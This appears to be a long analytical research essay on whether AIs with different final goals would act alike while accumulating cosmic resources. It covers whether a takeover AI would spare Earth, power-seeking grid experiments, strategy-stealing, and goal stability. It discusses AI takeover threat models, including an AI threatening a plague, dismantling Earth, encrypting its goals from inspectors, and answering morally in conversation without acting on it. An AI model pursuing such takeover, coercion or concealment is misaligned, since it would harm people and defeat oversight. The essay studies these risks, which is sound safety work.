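Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that such errors should become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system able to grasp such reasons is unlikely to end up with a goal as crude as collecting keys.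 This is some evidence that such models understand what people want, but weak evidence of how they would act, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and not act on it when it controls real resources.

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that the reward used in training need not be the trained system's goal. Good performance on a simple task may require complicated internal processes that involve many considerations. This is a reason not to infer a simple goal from a simple reward. By the same reasoning, a reward for something harmless doesn't guarantee a harmless goal.

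Having the wrong goal is also different from having a goal that leads to accumulation. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned in Thorstad's sense (its goals are undesirable from a human perspective), but it may have no interest in other galaxies, while a perfectly aligned benefactor might want all of them. The shared strategy depends on whether training produces patience and an unlimited appetite, and the tomato and key examples provide little evidence about patience. Ordinary tasks discourage both traits. A request to book a flight by Friday has a deadline, a point at which the job is done, and usually some limits on how to do it.

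A mixed goal makes prediction harder. If an agent wants many small, limited things but also has a faint, unlimited desire for something in the distant future, that desire will dominate its behavior once it has enough resources. By the reasoning of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a finite dislike of harming people would restrain the agent only until the gains elsewhere outweighed it. Thorstad's case therefore requires a trained system's limits to apply to all of its conduct and to hold even when the possible gains are enormous, which is more than having mostly ordinary and decent desires. People who expect accumulation need to show that training leaves some unlimited, far-sighted desire in the system. The theorems can't show this because they begin with agents that already have goals.

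## What differs while both agents are still accumulating

Suppose the paperclip maker and the benefactor both have the patient, unlimited goals that lead to the shared strategy, and neither has begun to spend its resources. They build the same kind of Dyson swarm and launch the same kind of probes, but they can still differ in what they leave untouched, what they write into their probes' memory, which resources they prefer and how they treat any minds they put to work. Earth is a good test case because Taylor expected a friendly AI and a paperclip maker to agree on turning most of it into computing hardware.

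### The price of leaving the Earth alone

A complete Dyson swarm inside the Earth's orbit would cut off the planet's ordinary sunlight. To spare the Earth, the agent would have to leave a gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), estimates what the gap would cost. (Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor once worked.)

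The Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to every stranger who would like it. He could send it if he wanted to, but then his wanting to would explain the gift, and his wealth would explain very little. Yudkowsky was answering people who think the solar system is so large that a superintelligent AI would have no use for the Earth's portion. An agent with no interest in the Earth's inhabitants does slightly better without the gap, so it leaves none.

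The figure is a minimum. Because light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole disk, a plain hole in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to be very wide to let all of that light through. Such a hole would release about 30,000 times as much light as reaches the Earth, though the agent could catch nearly all the excess with collectors farther out. The agent would also give up the Earth's material, about 0.2% of the mass of the planets.

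Time probably matters more than light or material. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, admittedly speculative notes from an AI safety organisation, estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. On Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in five billion, a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. This is a smaller fraction than the share of sunlight lost, but probably a larger loss, because it is a fraction of some 20 billion galaxies rather than of one star's output.

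Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping only digital copies of their minds might take around a trillionth.

Security could matter more than any of this. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a month's delay is about as bad as a one in 12 billion chance of losing everything. If people left free on the Earth were more likely than that to wreck the agent's plans, perhaps by building a rival AI, the danger would outweigh the delay. Both agents therefore have a reason to prevent this, but the benefactor also has a reason to do so without harming people.

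### Agents that care slightly

Whether an agent with only slight concern for people would make such a small sacrifice depends on how people count in its goal.

An agent that sets aside a billionth of its resources for people can easily accept a month's delay. But suppose a paperclip maker instead adds a fixed value for each surviving person to its count of paperclips. The Earth contains enough iron for roughly 1.9 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, and about 8 billion people. If the agent had to choose between the people and the iron, it would spare the people only if it valued each life at more than about 240 quadrillion paperclips, so an agent that valued each life at a billion paperclips would still take the Earth apart.

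The strictest version of the benefactor, which wants only the largest number of flourishing lives, has the same problem. It would compare the 8 billion people now alive with the lives it could create elsewhere. By delaying a month, it would lose about a third of a galaxy, or perhaps 17 billion stars. It would therefore dismantle the Earth, and would preserve the inhabitants only if that took fewer resources than creating equally happy people from scratch. Taylor's prediction fits such an agent fairly well.

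Taylor's claim that the two AIs would agree about the Earth is weaker if the friendly AI also gives weight to what living people want. A commenter on Taylor's later post, *On Eating the Sun* (2025), argued that humanity would probably not dismantle the Sun if it remained in control. The commenter thought that under any roughly democratic system, many people would want to go on living on the Earth in their physical bodies and have children there. Taylor attributed the agreement between her two AIs to superhuman reflection, so she could reply that these people would change their minds if they thought for long enough. Nobody can check that now, so it is safer to say only that the two agents might agree about the Earth.

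Yudkowsky's essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), and several replies there discuss agents that care slightly about others. One commenter objected that people would be asking to keep something they already had, not for a gift. In the commenter's version of the Arnault comparison, Arnault seizes a company that earned its founder $77 a year, and the founder asks for a $77 pension to avoid starving. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree. Another noted that Arnault had given around $100 million to charity. Others answered that he chooses which causes to support, and that an AI with some generosity might also prefer other causes to humanity.

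An AI might care a little about someone's survival but not enough to keep them alive, according to another reply in the same discussion. Suppose the AI would pay a dollar for that person's survival. On today's Earth that might be enough, because air is free and food grows in fields. Once machines were turning the planet into a Dyson swarm, air and food would be expensive manufactured goods that a dollar could no longer buy.

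Impatience can have a similar effect. An agent with a discount rate of 0.1% a year loses about one part in 12,000 of its future value from a month's delay, which is 5 million times the share it loses because galaxies move out of reach. Redwood Research mentions this exception and two others: several AIs might be racing and unable to agree on a pause, or an AI might never get round to a priority as small as keeping people alive. Even so, Redwood guesses there is about a 70% chance that an AI which had seized power would have some small motivation to keep people alive and that this would be enough to protect them from its industrial expansion. That motivation could come from the AI's own preferences or from payment by other powerful beings. In a reply, one reader put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Neither figure is based on data about such systems.

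The kind of concern an AI has for humans matters as well as the amount. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might preserve people only after editing them to suit its other preferences, much as nature lovers would happily remove agonizing parasites from nature. An AI might also grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. They present these as illustrations rather than forecasts, but the examples show that an observer couldn't conclude that an AI was benevolent just because it had left the Earth in sunlight.

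### What the probes carry

Suppose instead that both agents convert the Earth. Their probes may have identical engines, shields and mining tools, but each probe must also store its agent's final goal.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines such an agent's goal as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. The agent has the same reason to give this goal to its copies as to keep it unchanged in itself. Its probes therefore store a rule for counting paperclips in the part of memory where the benefactor's probes store an account of what makes a life go well.

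The two agents build probes with different goals. It is true that both build probes that share their builder's goal, but that description leaves out what the goal is, just as saying that two parents each teach a child their own language leaves out which language.

If someone secretly swapped the two goals just before launch, so that each fleet carried the other agent's, the probes would follow the same routes, and nothing in their outward behaviour would reveal the swap while they only gathered resources. But the paperclip maker's fleet would eventually fill its galaxies with people, and the benefactor's would fill its galaxies with paperclips. Each agent would therefore go to great lengths to prevent the swap, and would have reason to treat the other's probes as competitors even while they behaved exactly like its own.

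The goals may also differ in size. Arbital's upper limit for a compactly described goal is 1,000 bits, and a rule for counting paperclips might come close to that if the probe already knew enough about the world. An account of flourishing would probably be much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a shorter alternative, in which the AI's goal refers to humanity and to what people would want if they were wiser and knew more. They think this might be possible in principle but is far beyond current methods. Unlike the paperclip maker, an agent with this goal would need information about actual people to work out what the goal meant, so it would have to preserve that information from the beginning.

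Either agent could leave its goal out of the probes at first and program them to gather resources while waiting for radio instructions on what to make. The probes would need a way to recognize their owner's message, such as a secret key of a few hundred bits. This key would be almost the only difference between the two fleets, but it would determine what became of every galaxy they reached. Anyone who obtained the key could take over the fleet. An agent worried about theft might prefer to include the goal from the start, despite the risk that copying errors would gradually change it.

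An observer who captured a probe might read its goal long before it built anything. But the agent could encrypt the goal, or the probe's software could store it in a form that outsiders couldn't interpret. Even if no observer can tell, the agents are acting differently by giving their probes different goals.

### The same resources in a different order

Both agents want energy and matter, but they may value the same source differently. In *On Eating the Sun*, Taylor calls the Sun "the most nutritious thing that's reasonably close" for an agent that wants computers. She draws on work by physicist Seth Lloyd, who found that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. A similar limit applies to its memory. By this measure, an agent that wants computation should rank objects by mass.

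A paperclip maker that insists on iron has to consider how much iron an object contains and how hard that iron is to extract. The table compares four objects, assuming that Jupiter has the same proportion of iron as the Sun. The last column gives the energy, in megajoules (MJ), needed to lift enough raw material off the surface to yield one kilogram of iron.

| Object | Mass (Earth = 1) | Iron content | Energy per kg of iron |
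|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 333,000 | 0.13% | 150 million MJ |
| Jupiter | 318 | 0.13% | 1.4 million MJ |
| Earth | 1 | 32% | 200 MJ |
| Mercury | 0.055 | about 70% | 13 MJ |

The agent that wants computation ranks the resources from top to bottom, and the one that wants easily obtained iron ranks them in reverse, but neither would necessarily mine them in its order of preference. Both need solar collectors early on, and Mercury is a good source of material for those, so both might start there. The general reason comes from the turnpike theorems, which show that an agent should choose resources for how well they help it grow while the end is far off. The paperclip maker would eventually want the Sun too, since it contains over a thousand times as much iron as the Earth.

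The difference matters sooner when a step is irreversible. Matter that falls into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into iron releases about 0.9%. An agent that needs energy to run computers gets about six times as much from the black hole. But an agent that wants paperclips can't make them from what has fallen in, while fusion leaves 99% of the mass as iron. The two agents should build different power stations if they process large amounts of matter during accumulation. They could put off this choice for a long time, because launching the probes takes so little energy.

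Goals about particular places change the order more drastically. An agent that wants people to keep living in today's cities puts the Earth first, even if it could get little iron or energy there.

### Minds put to work

Accumulating resources takes a lot of thinking, such as designing spacecraft, supervising mines and predicting how people or rivals will react. The agents might do some of this with separate digital minds, which they could create by the billion and delete when a task was finished. They might also test plans on detailed simulations of people. Nobody knows whether such programs could feel anything, but the benefactor would care about the answer far more than the paperclip maker would.

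Their numbers could be enormous. Yudkowsky notes that a human runs on about 100 watts. If each digital mind needed the same, a millionth of the Sun's output could power around 4 × 10¹⁸ of them, nearly 500 million times the current human population. This workforce could include almost everyone alive in the solar system while using a negligible part of the agent's energy.

Suppose a paperclip maker can choose between two designs for its workers. Both kinds do the same work, but one is contented, while the other suffers constantly and would get the fleet ready a year sooner. The paperclip maker chooses the suffering workers, because it gains a few galaxies and loses nothing it cares about. If the contented workers were faster, it would choose them instead, but their welfare would still play no part in the decision.

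A benefactor might also choose the suffering workers if it adds up happiness and suffering across all of history. The extra galaxies could support something like 10³⁵ happy people at a time for billions of years, which far outweighs a year of misery for 4 × 10¹⁸ workers. But a benefactor that refuses to create miserable lives as a means to happy ones would wait the year and lose about one part in five billion of what it could reach. So the division here is between agents that protect those who exist during accumulation and agents that don't, and agents one would call benevolent can be on either side.

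A protective benefactor also needs different knowledge. Before it runs its programs in large numbers, it has to find out which of them can suffer, so it can't put off studying consciousness until the spending phase. The paperclip maker might study consciousness to predict other agents better, but it doesn't need to know whether its own mining software can suffer.

### How alike the agents remain

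The agents' actions match closely when described in broad terms such as "collect sunlight" and "launch probes", but less closely when the description includes who lives on the Earth, what the probes will eventually build and what it is like to be a worker. These differences can involve so few resources that they hardly affect the case that the agents act alike. A protective benefactor that lets sunlight through to the Earth can still use more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output exactly as the paperclip maker does.

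But that is a poor measure of how much the differences matter to the people and other minds affected, who may live their whole lives during the accumulation phase. It is also a poor measure of how hard the goal is to detect. An inspector who checked random parts of the swarm would be very unlikely to find the gap, while anyone on Earth could look up and see whether the Sun was still there.

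## What happens when accumulators with different goals compete

The paperclip maker and the benefactor follow the same strategy because both need matter and energy. If they start in the same solar system, they become rivals, because once one has turned Mercury into solar collectors, the other can't. Each agent can use almost any resource for its own goal, so both have reason to take nearly all the same resources.

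Two paperclip makers that want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible have no reason to compete for resources, because each is content with paperclips that the other makes. If a benefactor replaces one of them, the two agents compete for every tonne of metal, even though the mines and probes look the same as before.

### Experiments with two agents on a grid

Turner and colleagues' measure of power is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and a colleague extended this measure to two agents that share a small grid. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. At each step, both move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and each then receives a reward that depends on both agents' positions.

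The human agent first learns the best way to act while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it. They repeat this for many randomly chosen pairs of goals and calculate each agent's power for every pair of positions. Finally, they correlate the two agents' power to check whether the positions that are good for one agent are also good for the other. A correlation of 1 means the agents' interests in positions match perfectly, and a negative correlation means they tend to conflict.

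On a grid of nine cells, the correlation between the two agents' power was 1 when their goals were identical, because they always received the same reward. When their goals were unrelated, it was about −0.5. The human agent had the most power when it was in the centre, with many cells in reach, and the AI was stuck in a corner. This conflict over positions disappeared once the correlation between the agents' goals reached about 0.2.

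Harris then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and again gave them unrelated goals. The table shows the correlations between the two agents' power, with and without a rule that they may not occupy the same cell.

| Weight of each step relative to the one before | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

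The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand next to each other and so prefer to keep apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor by standing near the exit. The AI had the most power in exactly the positions that let it do this. The option appeared fairly abruptly once the weight rose above 0.9.

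In the table, far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones when they could share a cell, and equally opposed when they couldn't, so the results don't show that patience makes agents more hostile. The experiments also differ from a contest over planets, because neither agent gathers or uses up anything, and the human agent can't adjust its behaviour to the AI as a real rival would. Much of the conflict probably arises because the rewards depend on both agents' positions, so the AI changes what the human agent can get whenever it moves. Harris describes the findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. They do show that two agents with unrelated goals can have opposed interests in the positions they occupy on the way to those goals.

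In a reply to a reader, Harris applied the measure to a paperclip maximizer. The maximizer would first accumulate power, perhaps by turning the Earth into computers, and makers of thumbtacks, safety pins and pencils would pass through the same "way station". It would then spend its power until it had none, because a universe full of paperclips is useless for any other purpose. Harris suggested testing this by tracking an agent's power along its route to see whether it rises and then falls. If the account is right, these agents would look alike because they all pass through the same powerful state, and they would fight each other for it.

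### Happy civilizations and locusts

A rival might also treat expansion as its final goal and never intend to stop. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts took nearly everything, something like Land's picture could come true through selection, because the only purposes left in the universe would be the drives themselves.

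Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, before they begin to create happy lives. Until then, their only handicap is that their probes must carry instructions about what to do at the end. A probe already needs star maps, engineering knowledge and the software to use them, which might take up many exabytes. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would add about one part in a billion to that data. A billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte, far more than a short description of a goal requires. Most of a probe's mass is engine, fuel and shielding, so he supposed that the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four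 days at nearly the speed of light.

A four-day difference would still decide who got the galaxy if the first to arrive kept all of it and every journey went exactly to plan. But collisions, repairs and the uneven spacing of stars would make arrival times vary. If each side's arrival varied randomly by even a year or so, the Eudaimonians would arrive first about 49.7% of the time.

The handicap would matter in an endless universe because the gap would keep growing, and the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. The accelerating expansion of space prevents this by limiting how far either side can go.

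*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a more pessimistic picture. It considers a wave of colonists who settle around stars and launch "seeds" towards stars farther out. Nobody can enforce property rights in places that nobody has reached yet. After many rounds, the only colonists near the leading edge are those whose strategy gave them the highest sustainable average speed. Everyone who stopped to enjoy a star system has fallen behind. The commons of the title are the unclaimed stars, which the colonists burn up to reach the next ones sooner.

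Shulman accepted part of this. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources, as long as doing so increased the resources they could eventually turn into happy lives. They would stop as the universe filled up, because faster rockets would be useless with no unclaimed territory left to reach.

A toy model helps to separate the two claims. Suppose that each civilization holds half a galaxy and that the two compete for V galaxies of new territory. Each can burn some of what it holds, and its share of the new territory equals its share of the total burned. The Locusts burn everything. If the Eudaimonians burn an amount c, they end up with

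0.5 − c + V × c/(c + 0.5)

This is largest when c = √(V/2) − 0.5, or when they burn all they have if the formula gives more than that.

| New territory (galaxies) | Share of their holdings the Eudaimonians burn | Share of the new territory they win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 42% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 50% |

While there is plenty left to win, the Eudaimonians match the Locusts and get an equal share. The Locusts gain an advantage only near the end, when the Eudaimonians would rather keep what they have. So the model supports Shulman on how the rivals divide the universe, but it supports Hanson on waste, which occurs even without Locusts. Two civilizations that both want to keep as much as possible, but for different purposes, would each burn half their holdings to compete for one galaxy and all their holdings to compete for two. Both would keep much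 more if they agreed on a border.

How much of their resources the rivals would use in the race depends on how much more territory they would gain by using more. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. Over a million light years, though, that saves about 9,000 years, which is more than enough to matter if the first to arrive keeps the galaxy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, the slower fleet uses so little of a star's energy that the faster one would still leave nearly all of it. The rivals could also put their extra resources into more probes or into weapons, but nobody has a good estimate of how much that would help them.

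The effect of selection also depends on how many stops the colonists make. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there are only a few generations. The paper adds that the earlier plan for such flights was not designed for speed, and that competition among the settlers might lead to a different plan.

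Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants can choose what kinds of colonists there will be if they coordinate strongly enough during a crucial period. Otherwise, competition will determine which kinds there are.

### Selection for patience

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general claim in 2013: "What natural selection selects for is patience." He was rejecting the common assumption that evolution rewards selfishness, so that ruthless competitors must eventually replace altruists. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) quotes Christiano's sentence and disputes it.

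Like the argument about the two accumulators, Christiano's reasoning starts from the idea that an altruist who plans for the long term has as much reason to gather resources as an egoist. Patient investors end up with most of the money. People who care what the government will look like in a hundred years use their political influence on that, while others use theirs on this year's disputes. Christiano thinks animals look selfish because they can't plan backward from a distant goal, so they need urges that make them multiply without understanding why. Agents that can plan don't need such urges, so selection doesn't favor one set of long-term values over another. This assumes that agents can pass on their values intact, which animals and human institutions do badly.

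Under the spending formula for diminishing returns, a small difference in patience could lead to a large difference in wealth. If two agents with e = 1 start equal and earn a return of 3% a year, one with a discount rate of 0.1% ends up about 8,000 times as rich after a thousand years of growth as one with a rate of 1%. But an agent with e = 2 that doesn't discount the future at all grows by only 1.5% a year, so it falls behind even the less patient of the first two, which grows by 2%. Selection favors low spending whatever the reason for it, and patience is only one reason. It therefore favors goals without steeply diminishing returns, regardless of whether the agent values paperclips or lives.

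Crawford attacks Christiano's further conclusion that the future will probably be good, which also requires that most patient people have decent values. He models groups in a population with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing strategies:

growth of a group's share = its share × (its rate of spread − the average rate)

In one of Crawford's examples, patient people with good values start as 1% of the population. If they spread at a rate of 1.5 a year and everyone else at a rate of 1, they make up about 60% of the population after ten years. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care strongly about the distant future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The share of patient people with good values now rises to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

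Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever, but he thinks it equally implausible that well-meaning groups would always spread faster than all fanatical ones. His numbers are illustrations, not estimates. His example is consistent with the claim that selection favours patience, since the winners in it are patient too. But it also shows that selection for patience need not favour agents who value lives over paperclips.

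Another of Crawford's criticisms does threaten the claim itself. Patient people who know how much is at stake, and how uncertain the consequences are, may hesitate to do anything drastic. People who care only about the next few years may not hesitate, and their decisions can still have lasting effects, for example when they reshape institutions for their own benefit. This is a good point about human politics, but it applies less well to a long contest between capable accumulators. An agent that spends its resources now will have less influence later, unless it has already done something irreversible.

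### How to steal a strategy

Christiano's later post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) restates the same idea as a claim about shares. The name comes from a proof about board games, which shows that one player can't have a guaranteed win because the other could use the same winning strategy.

Suppose an AI that wants paperclips controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the following argument:

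1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. Whatever the AI does to gain influence over the distant future, each group can do something equivalent.
3. If all hundred parties follow equally good strategies, none of them has an advantage, so each can expect the same share of the future.
4. The humans therefore end up with 99% of it.

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption that humans can acquire as much "flexible influence" as an AI with the same resources. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the very long run. The third step also requires total influence to be fixed, so that one party's gain is always another's loss. Taylor's theorems cover only special games of that kind.

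Christiano's example of an easily copied strategy is making money. A friendly AI can do exactly what an unfriendly one does and put the profits into a different bank account. Some strategies are harder to copy. Favouring partners who share one's values, for example, works better for people with common values than for people with rare ones, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the other way round.

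If the assumption holds, each agent ends up with the same share of the resources as it started with. Suppose the benefactor begins with 99% and the paperclip maker with 1%. Because they gather, build and launch in the same way for millions of years, their shares stay the same, regardless of which goal is better. When they spend their resources, 99% of the galaxies contain people and 1% contain paperclips.

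Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail. Some readers have concluded from the same list that the assumption is false too often to be useful. Most of the failures have one of three causes: some goals are easier to pursue than others, some agents care about more than the distant future, or the total is not fixed.

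### Goals that are easier to pursue

Christiano worries most about a failure of delegation. If people know how to build powerful AI but every such system ends up wanting paperclips, building one is an excellent strategy for anyone who wants paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else. Human organisations have a milder form of this problem. It may be easier to run an effective company or ministry that pursues something measurable, such as quarterly sales, than one that pursues what its members really care about.

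Simple goals may also make cooperation easier. Two AIs with explicit goals could agree on a precise compromise between those goals and then work as a single agent. People who haven't yet worked out what they want can't make such an agreement, but Christiano thinks they could manage fairly well with other arrangements, such as sharing the proceeds of joint projects equally, voting on certain uses of them, or holding a lottery for control. He takes more seriously the possibility that some ideas are easier to spread. If clever arguments can convert people to "make the universe as complex as possible" more easily than to subtler values, people with the subtler values can't copy the method.

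In the comments, the writer Wei Dai argued that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that respects its users' wishes might also have to respect their mistakes, and would then lose to one that didn't. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy themselves. They can ask for resources that remain under their control and leave the method to an AI that understands the situation better than they do. This answer is reasonable if people can solve the delegation problem by building an AI they can trust with such a broad request.

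These failures mainly affect the early part of a contest, when humans are still involved. The paperclip maker and the benefactor are already expert strategists who know what they want, so neither needs to learn strategy from the other. The benefactor may still have a small disadvantage whenever it delegates, because it is harder to check whether a distant colony is promoting flourishing than whether it is making paperclips.

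### Caring about more than the distant future

People want to influence the future, but they also want to eat, travel and bring up children. Suppose an AI with 1% of the resources spends all of them on long-term influence, while humans, who hold the other 99%, spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total spending on influence, so it can expect about 9% of the future instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could reduce by taxing those who save.

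Humans are also fragile. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems that people depend on. People could not make the same threat in return, though the AI's machinery would have weak points too. In an emergency, a friendly AI could put people in cold storage and revive them later. That would remove most of the weakness, but hardly anyone would like it. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, an enemy can also attack it by changing that person's mind. To prevent this, the person could talk to others only under strict controls, which might be even harder to accept than physical isolation.

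A benefactor that protects living people has the same weaknesses. Without rivals, delaying a month to spare the Earth loses it almost nothing, but in a race it could mean arriving a month late at every galaxy. On long journeys, random variation in travel times may well be larger than that gap, as in Shulman's example. But in the first weeks of a contest inside the solar system, machines whose numbers double quickly can turn a short lead into control of most of Mercury.

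Similarly, an agent that refuses to seize what belongs to others may fall behind a rival that is willing to. Christiano thinks a strong enough scruple of this kind probably breaks the assumption altogether, unless the majority agrees to suppress anyone who doesn't share the scruple.

### Threats and mutual ruin

The argument for equal shares also fails if the parties can destroy what they are competing for. Suppose agents that want X hold 99% of the world, agents that want Y hold 1%, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Christiano points out that the X-agents can't match this, because the same threat could gain them at most the other 1%.

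If the Y-agents value every share in proportion to its size, the threat is worth making whenever it has more than a 2% chance of success, because they risk a 1% share to win 50%. The X-agents do better to give in if they think the Y-agents are more likely than not to carry out the threat. But the threat is pointless if the X-agents have a firm reputation for never giving in.

Caring about the outcome can be a disadvantage here, as a small game from online discussions of strategy-stealing illustrates. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. The table shows how much each player values each outcome.

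| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A prefers to win but thinks B's victory is much better than ruin. To B, A's victory is as bad as ruin. A moves first and can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruin for both. A can also surrender, which lets B win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same choices with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

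To find A's best move, start with B's. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can therefore expect:

- 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button
- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing it to B
- 2 from surrendering

A surrenders, and B gets everything without pressing the button, even though A moved first and had the same powers. A could be as reckless as B and press the button, but it would then expect 1.8 instead of 2, because A has something to lose that B doesn't.

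The result depends on how much A values B's victory. If that value were below 1.8, A would press. For a benefactor facing a pure paperclip maker, the value might be close to zero, since a universe full of paperclips contains no more happy lives than a ruined one. Such a benefactor would be as willing to risk ruin as its rival. The game is more dangerous for an agent whose rival would do a tolerable job, such as a benefactor facing a ruler who would keep most people fairly happy but rule forever. The same is true if the paperclip maker promises to leave the Earth and its people alone and the benefactor believes the promise.

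Even without threats, agents with different stakes may take different risks. An agent with 1% of the world's resources gets only about 1% of the benefit from making a dangerous technology safer, so it has a reason to leave that work to the majority and spend its own resources on growth. Christiano doesn't expect this recklessness to be decisive, because he thinks it is much easier to destroy the world on purpose than by accident. He adds that future technology could change this.

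Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who gave a talk on whether good values can compete, considers failures of strategy-stealing a deeper threat than the waste that competition causes. Waste shrinks the total for everyone, but when agents with other goals can't copy a strategy equally well, the agent using it takes a growing share of whatever remains. Christiano is more hopeful, partly because a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful rather than copy its strategy. But the majority first has to know which agents want something harmful, when those agents may still be behaving like everyone else.

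## Whether the final goal survives the wait

In all of these contests, each agent keeps the final goal it started with. This is the fifth premise of the argument, and it has to hold for far longer than people have ever kept anything unchanged. If the paperclip maker's goal changes after 400,000 years, nobody will notice at the time, because its behaviour stays the same. But when it is time to spend its resources, it may fill its galaxies with something other than paperclips, or never start spending.

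### The case that means become ends

Land argued that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones. Eating, for example, helped our ancestors to have descendants, but a hungry animal wants food for its own sake. Land therefore treated the basic drives as the only real purposes. He ranked the drive towards greater intelligence highest because he thought a mind that keeps improving itself will beat one that holds back to serve some outside goal.

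*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026) defends this view. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind, but it argues that a goal like making paperclips wouldn't last through training, self-improvement and competition. To go on wanting paperclips, an agent has to keep its concept of a paperclip steady while its understanding of physics changes. It has to treat paperclips as its final goal even after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in training. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. The post argues that all of this takes effort, and that in a close race the agent would lose to a rival that simply wants more capability and doesn't have to make that effort.

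The post also uses human history as evidence. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but they invented contraception and built monasteries and particle accelerators. An urge to explore the next valley turned into cosmology. The post summarizes this as "the engine mutates the payload" and concludes that we should expect a much more powerful mind to change its goals even more.

Human history is good evidence that motives can shift to new objects as minds grow, but weaker evidence about an agent that guards its goal. Our ancestors never consciously aimed to reproduce, and they couldn't inspect their motives or back them up. Learning where a want came from also doesn't usually remove it. A mother who reads that her love for her children evolved because it helped spread genes will generally go on loving them. An agent has a reason to drop an accidental goal only if it also wants its goals to have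 a better origin.

### A goal that changes no behaviour

A deeper problem with the selection argument is that the agents behave alike. If the paperclip maker builds the same mines and launches the same probes as a rival that wants only capability, the two spread equally fast and selection leaves their shares unchanged. The more similarly agents behave, the weaker the selection between them. If all capable agents act on the same drives, selection can't remove the ones with other final goals unless merely having such a goal puts an agent at a disadvantage.

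Suppose two lineages start with one star each, and carrying a final goal reduces one lineage's growth rate by a fraction c. If both grow exponentially until the faster one has about 10²¹ stars, as many as are within reach, the faster lineage ends up 10²¹ᶜ times as large as the other.

| Slowdown from carrying the goal | Size of the faster lineage relative to the slower one | Share of the total held by the lineage with the goal |
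|---|---|---|
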